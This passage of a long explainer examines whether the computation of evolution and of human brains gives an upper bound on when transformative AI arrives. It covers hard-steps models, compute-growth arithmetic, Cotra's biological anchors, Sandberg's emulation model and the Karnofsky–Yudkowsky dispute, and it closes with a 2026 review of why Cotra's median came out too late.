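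There may also have been a very unlikely step just before humans. Crow and octopus brains may work in ways that can't be scaled up to human level, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess but can't easily be adapted to other work. The fact that no other living species has reached human level is some evidence for such a step, but humans may have prevented others from getting there. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that humans may have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction, although researchers still debate this. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents others from doing so, most civilisations will find no other species at that level on their planet, even if intelligence evolves easily.

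### Hard steps

The timing of evolution provides further evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a factor of about two of the time the Earth stays habitable. He saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be close to the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to live on a younger Earth. If it usually takes much longer, it will evolve on only a few planets before they become uninhabitable, and on many of those it will evolve late. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer and that intelligent life is rare.

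He attributed this to a few hard steps, which he describes in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as "against the odds within the allowed time". In the simplest model, the steps have to happen in order, and each has the same small chance of happening in any year once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is then proportional to t^n. Among the rare planets that complete all n steps, the last one happens on average at

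t = n/(n + 1) × habitable lifetime,

a formula given by Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. The Earth will probably become uninhabitable in roughly another billion years, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable lifetime. Since 4/5 is 80%, the best fit is four hard steps. Much larger numbers fit badly. The chance that a successful planet finishes all its steps in the first 80% of the time is 0.8^n, which is 21% for seven steps but only about one in five billion for a hundred.

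The timing limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some locks take a hundredth of an hour on average and others a hundred hours, but we hear only about the burglars who succeed, and in their attempts all the hard locks open after roughly similar waits. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open after a similar wait in a successful attempt. Four steps with a one in 10^250 chance each would therefore make intelligence as rare as Hard Intelligence does, and would fit the Earth's history as well as four steps with a one in a hundred chance each.

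Shulman and Bostrom add that we can't detect dead ends from the timing of evolution. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over, and most designs can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets would then never reach that level, while the few that did would have ordinary histories.

### The 2025 challenge

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired the ability to photosynthesise about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only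 three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. The first success can also prevent a second, as early oxygen-producing bacteria may have done by outcompeting any later ones before their chemistry was fully developed.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to changes in the Earth. People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only around 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but their alternative removes Carter's reason for rejecting the idea that intelligence evolves easily when conditions allow it.

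Watson agrees that the planet took a long time to change but thinks hard steps are still plausible. He adds periods to the model in which the next step can't happen yet, with a total length of Δ:

t = (n × habitable lifetime + Δ) / (n + 1).

If these delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. Astronomers may be able to test the first candidate. If many Earth-like planets have both oxygen and methane in their atmospheres, oxygen-producing photosynthesis probably isn't a hard step.

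Engineers don't have to evolve photosynthesis or cells, so for AI the important question is whether the last step, to human intelligence, was hard. Erdil argues in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that it wasn't, because apes became humans in a few million years and hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

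Who is right depends on when the wait for the last step began. If there were five hard steps in 4.5 billion years, the simple model gives about a 0.5% chance that a given step took 6 million years or less, but a 38% chance that it took 500 million or less. If only an ape could have taken the last step, Erdil is probably right. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. In that case, the wait was long enough for human intelligence to have been a hard step.

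### Putting a number on luck

Erdil started from the view that the bound should be multiplied by N. A commenter objected that running N separate worlds and picking the best one is much less useful than running a single world for N times as long. Erdil then compared the two in the hard-steps model, where simulating twice as many planets doubles the chance of success, while running one planet for twice as long multiplies it by 2^n, where n is the number of hard steps, because the planet keeps the steps it has already completed.

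Erdil used Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space to estimate that a planet has about a 10^-20 chance of producing an expanding civilisation within 10 billion years. To raise that chance to about even, a simulation would have to run f times as long, where f^n = 10^20. The correction is therefore about 20/n orders of magnitude. The table applies it to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

| Hard steps | Run must be longer by | Total (FLOP) |
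|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 4 | 10^5 | 10^46 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil used ten hard steps and called the resulting factor of 100 relatively insignificant. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil later allowed for a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47. That is close to the correction for three steps, the low end of what they give as Hanson's plausible range. Watson's two or three steps would require a correction of seven to ten orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt add that no correction is needed if every ability that matters to general intelligence appeared in the last 10 million years, since hard steps should be much further apart than that.

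Any of these corrections could be too small. The 10^-20 figure comes from a model of how far away the nearest expanding civilisations are, and nobody has observed one. If they are much rarer than the model assumes, the correction is larger, and Erdil acknowledges that N could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe. The corrections could also be too large, because some of the improbability may lie in the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers can skip. Another commenter suggested that evolution on Earth might just as easily have been unlucky, so the two possibilities would roughly cancel. Erdil replied that the apparent absence of aliens points towards good luck at some stage, unless civilisations usually fail after they become intelligent.

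### A search that only luck could finish

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, gives a reason why N might be enormous. It conjectures that the work needed to find a generally intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length, so that evolution could have succeeded only by extraordinary luck somewhere in an infinite universe. If evolution had to hit blindly on one exact sequence of only 3,300 bits, less than half a kilobyte, the odds would be about one in 10^1000. Guerzhoy pointed out that such intractability would imply an exponentially unlikely event unless P = NP, and the post accepts that such an event happened.

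The post's main argument is an analogy. Computer scientists know of problems where a fast solution to any one would give fast solutions to a huge class of others, and most computer scientists doubt that such a solution exists. General intelligence would be a similar "magic wand", since people could use it on any problem. To explain how apes became humans so quickly, the post divides intelligence into a hard part, which appeared by pure luck in a chimp-like ancestor, and an easy part, which worked with the hard part and which natural selection then rapidly improved.

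The analogy is weak. A commenter pointed out that engineers need any program that works, not the shortest or the best, and that theorems about how difficulty grows are little help in estimating how hard it is to reach one fixed level. The post's author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the difficulty does grow exponentially, and later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". Evolution also doesn't have to find a long sequence by chance all at once if shorter versions are already useful. Still, nobody has shown that useful intermediate designs lead all the way from a worm's brain to a human one. An upper bound based on rerunning evolution requires either that they do or that engineers can run enough trials to cross the gaps by luck.

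### Copying a brain that already works

The post itself recommends avoiding this problem by reverse-engineering the human brain. Human brains exist, however many planets failed to produce intelligence, and engineers who copy one don't have to find its design again. Even if Hard Intelligence is true, the effort needed to copy a brain doesn't have to be multiplied by 10^1000.

Engineers could also start a simulated evolution from copies of existing animals' brains. They would then need only the luck required to get from those animals' intelligence to human intelligence, though this could still be a lot.

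Copying a human brain leaves some things to chance, because a simulated infant would have a different life from the original. But we have plenty of evidence about how often infants develop normally, and the selection effect doesn't distort it. Billions of infants have grown up, and nearly all the healthy ones who heard people talking learned to talk. A copy could still fail if the simulation left out something that matters, but human development itself usually succeeds.

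## Turning a compute bound into a date

To turn a compute bound into a date, a forecaster has to estimate when people will be able to afford that much computation. If the affordable amount grows at a steady rate, then

years to wait = log₁₀(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is 18 orders of magnitude higher. If affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains about 0.56 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 3.6) each year and closes the gap in 32 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it closes the gap in 17.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected roughly the first growth rate, but the actual rate was the second.

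| What the computer simulates | FLOP | Wait from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Wait at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | 32 years | 17.5 years |
| Very simple neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^44 | 39 years | 21 years |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4 × 10^47 | 44 years | 24 years |
| Molecules (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 | 67 years | 36 years |

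The wait grows with the logarithm of the compute requirement, so enormous changes in the requirement have modest effects on the date. Raising it from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP, a factor of 10^19, only doubles the wait. An error in the growth rate can change the date just as much. Reaching 10^60 FLOP at the faster rate takes less than four years longer than reaching 10^41 FLOP at the slower rate.

Both rates are for effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Better ways of training language models don't reduce the number of operations needed to simulate a worm, so unless the algorithmic gains carry over, only the growth in raw compute matters for a literal rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten puts that growth at 3.6-fold a year, the same as the rate in the slower column, so that column is the safer one for a literal rerun.

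### Limits to growth

Steady growth in compute can't continue long enough to reach the largest figures. Even if a computer at room temperature erased one bit per FLOP and wasted no energy, Landauer's principle implies that 10^60 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^39 joules, which is all the energy the Sun gives off in 250,000 years. At the efficiency of a V100 chip, even 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 75,000 years.

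Cotra therefore capped each source of growth. In her model, as Epoch AI describes it, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years but stops falling after six orders of magnitude. Spending on a training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Better algorithms also lower the compute required, which for the evolution anchor halves every two years, from 10^41 FLOP to a minimum of 10^36.

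A rough calculation shows how tight these ceilings are. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so it could eventually buy 10^23. One per cent of American GDP was about $200 billion then and would be about $2 trillion in 2100 if the economy grew by 3% a year. The largest affordable run in 2100 would therefore be about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^36 that the evolution anchor would still require. That requirement is uncertain, so a run of that size could be enough. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported in his summary of the model that the evolution anchor gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Without the ceilings, steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would make a run of 10^41 FLOP affordable in 2052.

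### Levels of detail as dates

For a copied brain, the date depends heavily on how much detail the program needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy a computer fast enough to simulate a brain in real time at each level of detail in their table. They gave two dates for each level, because supercomputers had been getting ten times cheaper every 3.7 years and ordinary computers every 6.4 years.

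| Level | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6, and the dates for those levels span 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 or 19 years earlier, depending on the trend, so the budget affects the date less than the level of detail does.

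The first date was too early. V100 chips cost around $10,000 each, so a million dollars bought about 10^16 FLOP/s in 2019, a hundredth of what level 4 requires. The safer figure for level 4, 10^19 FLOP/s, would add almost four more years on the faster trend.

### Drawing the level at random

Sandberg later tried to combine these dates into a single forecast. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one, the program made these choices:

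1. It drew the necessary level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it.
2. It drew a budget between a million and a billion dollars.
3. It fitted an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar, so that growth eventually levelled off.
4. It drew a starting date for serious brain scanning within the next 30 years, then drew how long the scanning technology and the neuroscience would each take.

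In the model, a brain emulation arrives once the hardware, the scanner and the neuroscience are all ready. In the simulated futures where one arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates were between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

In another 20% of the futures, computers never became good enough, and the median leaves these out. The omission matters more in an earlier version of the model, which used different hardware data. Its median was 2059, five years sooner, but 51% of its futures never had enough hardware. If every future is counted, that version gives no date by which an emulation is more likely than not.

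The median date also depended on the shape of the growth curve. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curves with exponential ones, the median moved later, to 2115. Although exponential curves never level off, these followed the slower long-run trend instead of the faster progress after 2000.

The random draws represent Sandberg's uncertainty. The level of detail needed to emulate a brain doesn't vary from one future to another, so if level 4 is enough, every future that was assigned level 6 is wrong. Sandberg acknowledges that the model largely combines his own guesses and that he assumed the neuroscience could be solved. The model's advantage over a single date is that anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and run the model again.

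### A bound as one guess among several

Cotra's model combines guesses in a similar way, but its guesses are about the total computation needed to train a transformative AI. Epoch AI gives the weights and typical figures for her six anchors.

| Anchor | What training takes | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Up to 1,000 seconds of experience per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
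| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 10^6 seconds per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^6 to 10^9 seconds per data point | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with one adjustable number for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | higher | 10% |

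The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They assume a neural network that does ten times as much computation as a human brain for each second of experience, and estimate its training as

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

A data point is one attempt followed by feedback. A language model gets feedback after predicting a single word, while a program learning the strategy game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes to find out whether it has won. If an AI had to work for months before anyone could tell whether it had done well, training would take far more computation.

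Cotra told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work. She began with equal weights, which gave a median similar to her final one. She then lowered the weight on the lifetime anchor, partly because machine-learning models had always needed more experience than people do. She also reduced the chance that training would be very cheap, since somebody would probably have paid for it already.

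Combining the weighted anchors with the forecast of affordable compute gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Ahuja and Schmidt call the evolution anchor a soft upper bound. If 10^41 FLOP were a strict bound, all the probability would be at or below it. In Cotra's model, 10^41 is the median of the evolution anchor, which has 10% of the weight, so about 5% of the total probability is above 10^41 from that anchor alone. The 10% she assigns to "none of these" is also above it, so she allows at least a 15% chance that training takes more than 10^41 FLOP. The model also puts some probability close to 10^41, although an upper bound is no reason to expect the true requirement to be near it.

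Changing this anchor affects the forecast even if nobody ever performs 10^41 FLOP. If the figure rose to 10^60, which nobody could afford this century, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from 78% to about 73%, because the anchor had contributed about half of its 10% weight by then. The median of 2052 would barely move, because the anchor had contributed almost nothing by that date.

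Changing the weight on evolution can move the median date. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would give evolution only 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. If the other rows share the seven points this frees in proportion to their present weights, the chance before 2050 rises from 47% to about 51%. The increase comes entirely from moving weight to methods that need less computation, with no new evidence about how much they need.

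### Spreading probability below a distant bound

A distant bound has a much larger effect if a forecaster spreads probability evenly below it. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's defence of Cotra's method against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader asked what would change if rerunning evolution took 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. Another answered that if the bound were 40 orders of magnitude away instead of 20, each order of magnitude would get about 2.5% of the probability instead of 5%.

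This assumes that the requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between present compute and the bound. If the bound is 20 orders of magnitude away, the next four contain 20% of the probability, and if it is 40 away, they contain 10%. Compute growing 3.6-fold a year would cover four orders of magnitude in about seven years. Moving the bound from 20 to 40 orders of magnitude away, even though nobody expects to reach it, would therefore halve the chance of success in the next seven years and double the median wait from 18 years to 36.

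The first reader objected that a bound derived from a different method need not apply to neural networks. They might stop improving long before they reached human level, however much computation a rerun of evolution would take. The second replied that an even spread is only a starting point for someone who knows nothing except the two limits, and that other evidence should change it. In this reader's experience with algorithms, having a very slow method is often a good sign that a problem can be solved, and reductions of ten orders of magnitude are routine when the slow method takes this much computation.

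The second reader is right that a known solution is evidence, but the even spread is an extra assumption. Under that assumption, discovering a method that needs more compute would count as evidence that AI is harder, even though any method that needs less compute is still available if it works.

It's better to keep both bounds and estimate how likely each is to hold. Suppose a forecaster starting from 10^23 FLOP is 80% sure that 10^43 would be enough and 95% sure that 10^60 would be. If she spreads the probability evenly within each range, each of the first 20 orders of magnitude gets 4%, each of the next 17 gets about 0.9%, and 5% remains for higher figures. Her near-term probabilities then fall only if she doubts that 10^43 is enough, and not merely because someone has proposed a simulation that needs more compute.

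### Scenarios without probabilities

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* avoids choosing weights by giving scenarios without probabilities. It assumes that compute will be the main bottleneck and that AI companies will be about as good as nature at turning compute into intelligence. Under these assumptions, people should be able to develop human-level AI no later than when they can afford as much computation as nature used.

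The post doesn't include Cotra's horizon or genome anchors. It estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over 30 years, then multiplies a lifetime's computation by the number of lives in three versions of evolution:

| Version of evolution | Generations | Individuals per generation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^31 to 10^35 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 | 1 million | 10^35 to 10^39 |
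| Mammals | 1 million | 1 billion | 10^39 to 10^43 |

The ranges start at the case where companies are exactly as efficient as nature, when they should be centred on it. For example, 1,000 generations of 10,000 people make 10^7 lives, which at 10^24 FLOP each take 10^31 FLOP, the bottom of the first range. The ranges are therefore about a hundred times too high, which is harmless in an upper bound. A more serious problem is that these searches start from people or early mammals. They leave out the hundreds of millions of years it took to evolve a mammal's brain, so they give bounds only for engineers who already have a comparable brain design.

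The post assumes that spending on the largest training run levels off at either $1 billion or $100 billion. In its most favourable price scenario, the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by 35% a year for the rest of the century. A $100 billion run in 2100 would then provide about 3 × 10^38 FLOP, enough for most of the *Homo sapiens* range as published but not for the mammals. If a dollar bought only a million times as much computation as in 2020, the same budget would provide 10^34 FLOP, within the range for recent human history. The post does not estimate how likely each assumption is.

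The post also ignores algorithmic progress. Today's algorithms may be about as good as nature at using today's amounts of compute, but they would probably be much worse at using a million times more, because nobody has designed algorithms for runs of that size. Researchers will improve them as larger computers become available. The post treats this improvement as necessary to keep up with nature, so also subtracting it from the compute requirement would count it twice. Cotra considered this reasonable when the post's author discussed it with her. However, it makes the bound depend on researchers keeping pace with nature for decades, and the existence of brains and evolution doesn't guarantee that they will.

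### Affordable, feasible and finished

Forecasts often conflate the date when people can afford enough compute with the dates when they could create AI and when they have created it. If 10^41 FLOP is a true upper bound and becomes affordable in 2090, then enough compute for the working method that needs the least becomes affordable by 2090. But if researchers still lack the design or the data in 2090, they can't yet create AI, even though the compute bound was correct.

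Cotra told Filan that she uses the date when compute becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. The AI could arrive sooner if several specialised systems together had a large enough effect, or if programmers wrote some of the abilities by hand. It could arrive later if researchers lacked the data or the training environments. Sandberg's model treats hardware, scanning and neuroscience as separate requirements, and the last one to be met sets the date. In over 40% of the model's successful futures, the hardware was ready before the scanning or the neuroscience.

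In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts that Cotra's model "acts as if" compute were the only major obstacle, and doubts that anyone will create transformative AI in one giant training run. He still finds the model useful, because compute should be so plentiful by 2060 that only other obstacles could remain, and researchers would have had 40 years to work on them. He gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, compared with Cotra's 78% for 2100. He thinks her model is more likely to be too cautious than too optimistic, but says he shades his own estimates down because such a large claim carries a burden of proof. His dates are bounds only in a loose sense, since they depend on his judgement that researchers will probably solve the other problems in time.

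Even a feasible project takes time to finish. Filan noted that a run of 10^30 FLOP on a machine that performs 10^20 FLOP/s would take roughly 300 years. Cotra replied that much of the work can happen in parallel. With 100 million data points, for instance, researchers can often process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. She was less sure that this would work for the evolution anchor.

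A computer can simulate creatures of the same generation in parallel, but it has to simulate successive generations in order. To replay 10^16 seconds of evolution in ten years, it would have to run each creature about 30 million times faster than real time. If it ran them only a million times faster, a replay that people could afford to start in 2090 would finish around 2400.

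## The dispute over biological bounds and how the forecasts fared

Cotra's report started an argument about whether anyone can use the computation done by brains and evolution to estimate when AI will arrive. In 2021, Karnofsky published the main defence of the method and Yudkowsky published the main attack. Five years of evidence have since shown which of Cotra's numbers were wrong.

### Bounding a date without pinpointing it

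Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models. Climate scientists estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combine the estimates to predict a particular temperature. Cotra's model leaves out known factors that will almost certainly matter, so Karnofsky doesn't treat its median as the most likely year.

Some of these factors could delay transformative AI. Training data might be lacking, or there might be tasks that no program can learn by trial and error at any scale. Others could bring it forward. A new design, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, might need far less training, or profitable AI products might attract investment that leads to better chips and algorithms, and so to more products. Only a delay could make an upper bound wrong, because AI that arrives early still arrives before the bound's latest date.

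Karnofsky gives a probability for each of three dates, along with the range of other people's probabilities he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would take that to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50%. The 40 years to 2060 are about as long as the time since the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. He finds 2036 plausible, but every argument he has heard for a date that early needs several uncertain things to go right.

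Karnofsky gives even odds that transformative AI won't arrive by 2060, so that year isn't a strict upper bound on the date. He instead proposes limits on which forecasts are reasonable. He thinks anyone who puts the chance below 25% by 2060 has to explain what could hold AI back for 40 years when computation is so plentiful. That is a fair question, but the 25% figure comes from his judgement, not from a calculation about brains or evolution.

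### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case through an invented dialogue that begins with Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depended on how much computing power people had, how much they knew about building minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first of these.

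The notation for upper bounds can express this. D is the least computation that any working method needs. Let D(K) be the least needed by a working method that people with knowledge K could actually carry out. Then

D ≤ D(K),

and D(K) falls as people learn more. Moravec's figure may well have been above D, but a forecaster needs a figure above D(K). A bound on D is also a bound on D(K) only if people know how to carry out the method it is based on.

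Yudkowsky is confident that AI could match a person with less computation than a brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to finish any quick task in about 100 consecutive steps, and it makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can do parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't do consecutive steps all at once. In the dialogue, a character suggests that AI might require simulating a brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky grants that copying a particular person could take this much detail, but he finds it absurd that every simulated chemical would contribute to intelligence and that no design could manage with less. If he is right, the bound from brains is true by a wide margin, but he objects to using it to predict when AI will arrive.

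Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the bound from evolution. Researchers think about designs, test them and learn from the results, whereas natural selection keeps whatever happens to reproduce. He argues that the two use computation so differently that the amount evolution used is irrelevant to how much researchers will need. As an analogy, he says that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

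### Can more computation replace knowledge?

Cotra accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that this rate can't have held in the past. He calculates that it implies researchers could have matched AlphaGo using 2006 methods with 8 to 16 times as much computation, which he doesn't believe.

Christiano, whose comparison *Biological Anchors* (2022) quotes, found that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Modern hardware would have made the same victory more than a thousand times cheaper. But he also found that more computation alone could not bring the old programs up to 2015 standards. On this evidence, hardware looks more important than algorithms for matching an old performance cheaply, but less important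 for reaching a new one.

In the same discussion, Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with extra computation only within a certain range, and that researchers usually find an algorithm for the next range soon after they have enough computation to experiment there. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this would justify treating biological figures as upper bounds, because researchers would match evolution's algorithm once they had as much computation as evolution used, or sooner if that algorithm was not the best for that amount. Kosoy was suspicious of the assumption that performance would keep rising smoothly with computation across very different algorithms.

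Xu's suggestion is the premise that Karnofsky's bound needs, but it is only a generalisation from the history of computing.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he finds it hard to see how evolution's computation could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He thinks it's reasonable to reject the evolutionary figure as a median. In response to the comparison with electrical power, he says he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had become insect-like at about the power an insect uses, and he thinks computation has a somewhat similar record.

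They also disagreed about whether existing methods would keep improving. Yudkowsky suspected that a human-sized version of the exact GPT design, trained with the techniques of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT was a strong contender for transformative AI, especially with decades to improve it.

One commenter restated Yudkowsky's objection by separating the two kinds of bound. Calculating the computation needed to simulate all of evolution, in enough detail to be sure of capturing everything relevant, would give a true upper bound, and the commenter expected Yudkowsky to agree. But the figure wouldn't help in forecasting, because it would be vast and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Karnofsky answered that Cotra's evolution anchor still implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He added that a difference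 between two processes doesn't refute the guess that one will need no more computation than the other.

Karnofsky and the commenter were talking about different figures. Karnofsky's 50% relies on Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP, which covers only animals' nervous systems, and on better algorithms reducing even that. People might be able to pay for that much computation this century, but the figure is a guess about how well they will use computation. The commenter's figure, which would be a real bound, also includes the world those animals lived in, simulated at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. It could easily exceed 10^60 FLOP, which is more than people could afford.

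Another commenter questioned whether the two routes are as separate as Yudkowsky claims, because AI researchers have partly copied the brain. If they reverse-engineered it completely, they would have evolution's design, whatever method they used. That would make the brain's efficiency relevant to AI, but not the amount of computation evolution's search required.

A third discussion was about training data. One reader thought GPT-3's developers had been lucky that people had already written so much text, and doubted that such convenient data exists for harder tasks. Another replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to have 2,000 trained professionals produce data for five years, at $100,000 a year each. The first reader answered that companies can easily buy translations and labelled videos, but that nobody knows what data would teach the most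 difficult skills.

### Why Cotra's median was too late

By February 2026, when Astral Codex Ten published its review of Cotra's forecast, most of the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks she was right that AI would improve as developers used more computation, and nearly right about spending and chip prices. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. Raw computation also grew somewhat faster than she expected, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

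Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but can't measure their progress towards a system nobody has built. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without her adjustment, halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

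Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper, and Marius Hobbhahn correctly predicted faster progress. Hobbhahn also criticised the model for using single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms would improve, which made its range of dates too narrow. Cotra also left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, and expects overall growth to slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them and don't add more chips to compensate.

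Alexander reports that the corrected inputs give a date of 2030. That date comes from John Crox's 2025 update of a model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to let AI speed up AI research. The new growth rates alone brought Davidson's date for full automation of the economy forward to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also lowered the computation required. He did so because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a judgement that is much harder to check than a growth rate.

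Cotra's own anchors give a similar date without it. If effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7-fold a year, it passes her medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2031. This supports Alexander's diagnosis, provided that growth stays steady and the medium-horizon figure is about right.

Alexander's 2026 review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. His earlier *Biological Anchors* multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, which gives Cotra's 10^41, so the later figure is probably a mistake. The discrepancy does not affect his explanation of the late median, because the evolution anchor had almost no effect on dates before 2050.

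In a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem. To estimate how much less efficient AI would be than a brain, Cotra compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, although AI algorithms changed enormously in that time. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about D(K), which depends on what AI researchers know at the time.

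### Was the method wrong, or just one number?

Alexander partly defends Cotra, concluding that correcting a couple of inputs would have produced a very good forecast. A critic replied that the method itself had failed. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a modest factor. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of about five. But one wildly wrong guess ruins the product, and averaging several methods doesn't help if the person choosing them doesn't understand the problem.

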